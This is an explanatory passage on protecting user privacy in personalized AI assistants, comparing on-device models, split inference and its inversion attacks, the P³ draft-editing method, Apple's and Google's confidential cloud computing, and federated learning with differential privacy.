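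Lee and colleagues assume that the list of preferences already exists. If the list has no entry about health, EPIC would probably discard Ana's remark about keeping insulin cool.

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) build a user's profile from conversations with a home assistant. After each chat, the assistant's local model writes a short record of the topics, the user's preferences, the command and the plan the user approved. The software updates similar entries to avoid repetition. The assistant runs on a computer in the home with an 8-billion-parameter model, which is too large for most phones.

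### Who can still learn about Ana

If Ana's profile, her conversations and the model all stay on her phone, the provider and its human reviewers no longer have her data. A thief who breaks into the provider's database finds nothing about her, and would have to break into a million phones to collect a million profiles. Deleting her data is also easier, because she doesn't have to wait for a company to clear its logs.

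Anyone who can unlock the phone, or who steals it while it is unlocked, can still ask the assistant what it knows. On a family tablet with one shared account, the assistant might mention Ana's insulin to her children. A separate lock on the assistant would help in both cases.

Nightly backups of the assistant's files can put Ana's profile on a company's servers without her noticing. End-to-end encryption stops the company from reading the copy, because only the user's devices have the key. Google lists such encrypted backups among its protections. A backup also keeps anything Ana has deleted from the phone until the next backup replaces it. The developer could exclude the assistant's files from backups, but then Ana would lose her profile if she lost her phone.

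Local storage also doesn't stop the assistant from revealing private details in letters or through its choices, and small models may be worse at leaving those details out. Ana also has to trust the app and the phone's operating system not to upload the profile, including after an update.

### Asking a server for help

The larger drawback is the quality of the answers. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) compared small models that could read a person's past questions with larger server models that had no information about the person. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how well they covered what that person wanted to know. A 3-billion-parameter model with the history averaged 0.395, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 0.424 without it. In a second pair of models, the smaller one again scored lower, at 0.535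 against 0.546.

Huang and colleagues' home assistant answers locally. If the user isn't satisfied, it can consult a cloud model with the user's approval. It doesn't send the user's profile or details of the home, and it disguises the command before sending it. Other designs use the server for every answer and try to limit the user information exposed to it.

### Sending hidden states instead of text

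A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each turning one set of hidden states into the next. In split inference, Ana's phone runs the first few layers and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. Her words never leave the phone, and the provider doesn't have to release its whole model. The privacy risk is that the server might be able to work out her words from the hidden states.

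In theory, a language model's input can be recovered from its hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts almost always produce different hidden states. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two texts that produced the same hidden states, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact input from them.

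Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, used a simpler attack. Let F stand for the layers on the phone and h for the hidden states that the server receives. The server starts with random embeddings e, one for each token, and adjusts them until its own copy of F produces nearly the same hidden states:

e* = argmin distance( F(e), h )

It then replaces each embedding in e* with the token whose embedding is nearest. In tests on ten models, using general questions and questions that patients had sent to doctors, it recovered between 92% and almost 100% of the tokens on average.

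The patients' questions averaged 112 tokens, a length at which exact recovery from a stored embedding usually fails. Split inference gives the attacker more information, because it sends a separate list of numbers for every token. The server would easily recover Ana's much shorter message about Annecy.

Fan and Wang assume that the server knows the weights of the layers on the phone, as a provider that built the model normally would. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which the server lacks those layers. A simple attack trained on pairs of tokens and hidden states still recovered about 59% of tokens when the phone ran two layers, 44% with four and 35% with eight. The test set had only 221 examples, and results varied by about 10 points between runs. A better attack with more examples would probably recover more,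 and each extra layer adds work for the phone.

A personal adapter on the phone does not hide much either. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, studied models that volunteers run jointly, each computing some of the layers on their own machine. An attacker who was the last of four participants and knew all the weights recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews. On another model, the attack reached 85.4% without the attacker knowing the other participants' parts of the user's adapter.

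Attacks that learn from examples to reconstruct text from hidden states work best on ordinary conversation. In *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs*, Shu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a text generator on hidden states from lines of PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations between people playing characters. From the 20th layer of GPT-2 XL, the generator recovered word for word a line about making boats at weekends. In another example, it reconstructed "deep sea or fresh water?" as "water borne or deep sea?". Against a different model, the attack scored 0.56 out of 1 for word overlap on these conversations but only 0.15 on Wikipedia text, which contains many more names and technical terms. People's remarks to an assistant are more like the PersonaChat conversations than Wikipedia text.

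Adding random noise to the hidden states gives limited protection. Qu and colleagues still recovered 79.5% of tokens despite the noise, and they found that the usual defences either spoiled the model's answers or took too much computation. Fan and Wang propose adding noise in the directions that most disrupt reconstruction while changing the answer as little as possible. They report much better protection against their own attack with a small loss of quality, but an attacker who knew about the defence might adapt to it.

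Even a perfect defence for the input would leave the output exposed, because the server's layers determine the answer's words. If the packing list includes a pouch for insulin, that item came from the server. Ana therefore has to trust the server's operator not to reconstruct her messages, almost as much as if she had sent them as text.

### Letting the phone edit the server's draft

Salemi and Zamani keep the profile out of the server's input altogether. In their method, P³, the server receives only Ana's question and drafts ten tokens at a time. A small model on her phone, which has read the relevant parts of her profile, checks each token in turn. It compares the probability it would give the drafted token, P(T), with that of its own favourite, P(T*), and accepts the draft if

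P(T) / P(T*) ≥ 0.05

Otherwise, it substitutes its favourite and discards the rest of the draft. The server then continues from the corrected text.

Suppose Ana asks what to pack for Lisbon. The probabilities here are invented.

| Server's draft | First token the phone rejects | The phone's choice | Text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack light clothes, comfortable shoes and an umbrella for | "umbrella" (0.02) | "insulated" (0.50), ratio 0.04 | Pack light clothes, comfortable shoes and an insulated |
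| bottle to keep your water cold | "bottle" (0.01) | "pouch" (0.60), ratio 0.02 | …and an insulated pouch |
| for snacks and drinks | "snacks" (0.01) | "insulin" (0.70), ratio 0.01 | …and an insulated pouch for insulin |

The server wrote most of the sentence, and Ana gets her pouch. But the server needs the corrected text to continue, so it now has the word "insulin" too. P³ replaces some details in the server's copy with a [PII] label, but only those that match a pattern, such as email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and dates of birth. Ana could add "insulin" to a list of words to hide if she thought of it in advance, but she would also need to add "insulated pouch", which is a strong hint on its own.

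Salemi and Zamani tested P³ on forum questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, using each person's earlier questions as the profile.

| Average score | Qwen 2.5 models | Gemma 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Small local model with the profile | 0.395 | 0.535 |
| Large server model without the profile | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| P³ | 0.462 | 0.587 |
| Large server model with the profile | 0.492 | 0.640 |

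P³ kept between 90.3% and 95.7% of the score that full disclosure achieved, depending on the models and the subject, but the server model kept about 85% without knowing anything about the person. Measured from that baseline, P³ gained 56% of the possible benefit of personalisation with the Qwen models and 43% with the Gemma models, without ever sending the profile.

To measure leakage, the researchers gave an attacking model the question and answer from 200 cases. When it had to pick the person's profile out of five similar ones, it was right 22.5% of the time if the server had received only the question and 24% with P³, compared with 20% for guessing. When it had to pick a trait, such as occupation, religion or political leaning, from five options, its accuracy rose from 55% to 58.5% with P³.

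Those increases of 1.5 and 3.5 percentage points amount to three and seven cases out of 200, so chance could explain either of them, but the true leak could also be larger. Health was not among the traits tested. An average is also a poor measure of the risk to someone like Ana, for whom most answers would reveal nothing and one would reveal her insulin. The 55% matters more because it measures how much a question reveals before any personalisation. Rewording the questions made little difference, which suggests that the information came from their subject rather than their wording.

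P³ took 23.6 seconds per answer. The small model took 4.9 of those seconds and wrote 9.2% of the tokens. Both models ran on powerful data-centre graphics cards, and the small model would run more slowly on a phone. The researchers could not test GPT or Gemini because the companies' interfaces don't let a user change an answer partway through and have the model continue from there, an option the providers would have to add.

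Ana has to trust the provider to draft honestly. A provider that wanted to learn about her could draft phrases such as "Since you have no medical conditions" and see what her phone changed. The attacks in the test used only what the server would see in normal operation, so the test did not cover this.

### Sealed machines in the cloud

Another approach is to send Ana's request to a powerful computer whose operator can't see inside it. The computer's chips keep a program's memory encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine, in what is called a trusted execution environment or, more broadly, confidential computing. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. Ana's phone checks the statement and sends her request only if the software is on an approved list. The model processes her request as unencrypted text, so it can use the full profile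 and answer as well as any cloud assistant.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements.

| Requirement | What it means for Ana's request |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses it to produce the answer and keeps nothing afterwards |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical measures enforce the protections, so they don't rest on a company policy |
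| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way in, even to repair a fault |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't single her out without attacking the system as a whole |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published |

The service originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google Cloud, say the platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency. Apple controls the software wherever it runs, and Apple devices trust only software Apple has approved.

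Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, partly because of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. It keeps the encryption keys in a separate virtual machine and restarts the software that handles requests at short intervals. For parts that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, attestation draws on at least two independent manufacturers, so compromising one manufacturer isn't enough to defeat it. Apple can only add to its record of the Google machines in the service, and cryptography makes any other change detectable.

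Outsiders can check much of this. Apple has committed to publishing all the programs that run on the servers, providing research tools and giving researchers access to live machines through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find flaws. Apple (2026) has also issued an audit report, with Ernst & Young, on its controls over the system that sets up the servers, covering the year to April 2026. When Apple announced the move to Google Cloud, it said the full protections would be phased in over a summer preview period and promised more technical details later in the year.

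Google's equivalent is Private AI Compute. Google's *Private AI Compute* names two Pixel features that use it, Magic Cue's suggestions and Recorder's transcript summaries. The system runs on AMD-based trusted hardware and Google's own AI chips. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), nobody can log in to the AI chips to run commands, and relays run by other companies hide the network address a request came from. Separate anonymous tokens show that a user is entitled to the service without revealing who they are.

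Google's *Private AI Compute technical brief* links to public source code for parts of the system, including the tokens. Google also hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the overall architecture followed by closer work on selected components, which took 100 person-days in total. The firm found that someone who could observe the timing of messages through the relay might, in certain conditions, be able to identify a user. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many simultaneous users makes the timing hard to interpret. That is plausible when the service is busy, but less so when few people are using it, such as late at night.

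With either service, Ana has to trust the chip makers, whose hardware signs the statements, and the company that decides which software her phone accepts. Publishing the software makes it risky for a company to add a back door, because researchers might find it, but they may not find an accidental flaw in time. If the sealed machines keep nothing, Ana's phone has to store her profile and send the relevant parts with each request, so the risks from stolen phones and backups still apply.

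### Learning from many phones

Developers also want to improve the shared model using what people type, and the hypernetwork must be trained on many users' writing before it can generate an adapter for anyone. Federated learning lets them do this without collecting the text. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on its owner's data and sends back only the update, meaning the change in each weight. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the model and sends out the new version.

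An update can still reveal Ana's text, because anyone who has the update can compare the model before and after it learned from her, as in the attack on adapters. Encryption can limit this by letting the server see only the sum of many people's updates. But the finished model may still have memorised a rare sentence, and any of its users could try to extract it.

This is why federated learning needs differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the result. Each phone's update is a long list of numbers, and the software first scales it down if its length exceeds a limit C. The server then adds random noise to the sum:

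new model = old model + (sum of the scaled updates + noise) / number of phones

Suppose C, the limit on an update's length, is 1 and Ana's update has a length of 4. Her phone divides every number in it by 4, so she can't influence the model more than anyone else, however unusual her messages are. The noise has to be large enough to hide one update of length 1, whether a thousand phones take part or a million. Averaging over a million phones instead of a thousand makes the noise in the final model a thousand times smaller, so large companies can protect people this way with much less loss of quality. The protection covers everything Ana contributes in that round, not just one sentence. If her phone takes part in many rounds, the privacy budgets add up.

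The method's noise also hides anything that only a few people write. A model could learn that travellers ask about refrigerating medicine, but not the name of Ana's school, so her phone would still need its own notes or adapter for facts about her.

Ana has to trust the app to send only the update. If the server adds the noise, she also has to trust its operator to add it and not to look at her update first. Each phone could add its own noise instead, but the total noise would be much larger and the model would be worse.

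Training large language models on a phone takes too much memory, which makes the original arrangement difficult. Augenstein and colleagues describe a newer version that trains the model on a server inside a trusted execution environment. People's text leaves their phones in encrypted form, and they have to trust that hardware as they would with Apple's or Google's service. The researchers say their hypernetwork could learn from real users this way, but they tested it on public datasets and left training with differential privacy for future work.
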